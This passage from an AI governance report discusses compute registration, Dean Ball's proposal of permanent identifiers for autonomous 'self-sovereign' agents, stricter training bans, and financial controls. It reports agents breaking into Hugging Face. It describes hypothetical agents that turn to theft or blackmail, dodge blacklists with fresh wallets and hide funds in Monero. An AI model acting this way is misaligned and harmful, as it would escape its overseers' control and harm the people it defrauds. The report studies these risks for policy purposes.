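
Registration would affect peer-to-peer computing unevenly. Rahman would require it for clusters with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed a server with eight B200s, which has about 1,400 gigabytes, so all of them would have had to register. Most Vast.ai hosts would not have to register, nor would the owner of a single graphics card who contributed to Pluralis-8B.

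### Dean Ball's identities for agents

Customer checks assume the customer is a person or a company. In a 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer and former White House adviser, considers what to do about customers that are neither. He starts with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ball calls those agents rogue but not self-sovereign, because their parameters stayed on OpenAI's machines, which someone could have switched off. He expects self-sovereign agents to appear soon whatever governments do, partly because some people have told him they intend to release them.

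According to Ball, the only natural limit on such agents is that they have to pay for computing. He expects competition to push the price of ordinary online work down until it barely covers an agent's costs, which would make crime attractive. Agents might steal, or search data for secrets to use in blackmail. Laws and institutions can influence whether agents turn to crime, so he opposes a general ban, which would leave agents only illegal ways to cover their costs. He compares a ban to the War on Drugs, which in his view made the drug trade worse.

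Ball proposes instead that every agent have a permanent, unique identifier, much as Americans keep one Social Security number for life. If an agent acts for a person, the other side of a transaction should be able to trace it to that person. An agent with no person behind it would have an identifier of its own. Sellers could refuse to deal with an agent that committed crimes, and its assets could be frozen, while law-abiding agents could go on trading. He would still bar self-sovereign agents by default from some activities, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

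People would need identifiers too, but Ball wants to preserve anonymous speech. A social media account might prove that a human runs it without revealing who. However, he thinks it should probably be impossible to open an anonymous Amazon Web Services account with access to large-scale computing. This resembles Egan and Heim's proposal, but it does not define "large-scale". If the term means thousands of GPUs, the rule would miss an agent that runs on a single GPU.

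The incentive works only if honest work is profitable. None of the accounts of Automaton describes an agent that covered its costs, and Ball admits that independent work may be unprofitable. In that case few self-sovereign agents would exist, but those that survived might depend on theft or a human sponsor, and permission to trade would be of little use to them.

A second difficulty is that a program can create a new wallet instantly, and a blacklist would be useless if the program could get a new identifier as easily. Most agent registrations on Base lack a valid description file, so just letting agents sign up produces poor records. An identifier would have to depend on something scarce, such as a deposit or a responsible person. Ball discusses tying identifiers to the model, so that one agent's crimes could count against every self-sovereign copy of it, though he would require much more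 than a single offense. He hopes this would lead AI systems to align well the successors they help develop. But it would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong, and developers can modify an open-weight model until it is unclear whether it is still the same one.

Sellers would also have to check the identifiers. Vast.ai could do this when someone opens an account, and Pluralis's Authorizer could have done it for each machine that joined its run. On Akash, each provider would decide separately whether to check, and a customer without an identifier could rent from any that didn't. Ball doubts that the federal government could build the system, because Americans distrust national identity schemes, and says a company or nonprofit that doesn't exist yet may be best placed to do it.

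### Stricter bans and the case for openness

Some researchers want limits that would apply long before an agent could escape. Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement in 2025 that, as Rahman describes it, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal under supervision, and owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B all fall in the supervised range. The agreement would be much stricter than the rules in the EU and California, which let developers train larger models if they meet certain duties.

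Scher and colleagues see an agent running on a sufficiently capable model as a risk even if it earns its living honestly, so they want action before anyone trains that model. Ball accepts that capable agents will exist and tries to give them reasons to behave. His claim that nothing could have prevented them is a prediction, and it conveniently removes the strictest options from discussion. A commenter on his essay objected that people at AI companies keep calling the danger inevitable when they could stop creating it.

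Ball's reply to bans on open-weight models is that copies of existing models are already on computers around the world, and no agreement about future training would recall them. He considers it plausible that people need more open-weight models to defend themselves against agents that nobody controls. Supporters of decentralized AI similarly argue that ordinary people and smaller countries are safer when they can run their own capable systems. Kryś and colleagues add that decentralized training could help countries cooperate on AI, because each could keep its data within its borders.

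An open model helps defenders only if they can use it at least as effectively as attackers can. A company with a security team can search its own software for flaws before a hostile agent does, but a small business may never check for them.

### Financial rules for AI safety

The financial controls described so far, such as the GENIUS Act's freezing powers and the EU's coming ban on privacy coins at exchanges, target money laundering and sanctions violations. Few proposals would regulate money because of the risks of AI itself, and the clearest examples are small parts of larger plans. Ball would freeze the assets of criminal agents. Rahman recommends auditing organizations suspected of hiding purchases of AI hardware, much as banks look for customers who split a deposit to avoid a report. The Commerce proposal would also have let investigators link payments to computing, because providers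 would have recorded the wallets that foreign customers used.

Rahman's audits would add to existing law, because a company that buys chips through many small orders may be committing no financial crime, so its bank has no particular reason to report it. Assembling the hardware for a frontier model costs billions of dollars, which is hard to hide from suppliers, lenders and tax authorities. The audits would do little against someone who rents a few GPUs.

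Most of what a financial rule could do about individual agents is already possible. If an agent steals USDC, Circle can freeze the money under the rules that apply to any thief. If an agent defrauds someone on its owner's instructions, prosecutors can charge the owner. Existing law doesn't cover an agent that earns money legally, pays its own rent and has nobody responsible for it. A stablecoin issuer has no obvious legal ground for freezing that agent's money. A new rule could provide one, but Ball would let such an agent keep trading as long as it obeyed the law.

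Such a rule would also be difficult to enforce. A payment signed by a program looks the same on a blockchain as one signed by a person. Agents and other buyers make millions of x402 payments a month on Base, worth a few cents each, and no issuer could investigate them one by one. Nor could an issuer freeze savings that an agent kept in bitcoin or Monero.

An agent needs a machine to run on, whatever currency it uses, so a check by the machine's owner would work in every case. Sellers of computing are therefore a better target for an AI-specific rule than issuers of money. However, a useful check would have to cover rentals of a few GPUs, where the objections about cost, privacy and displacement are strongest.
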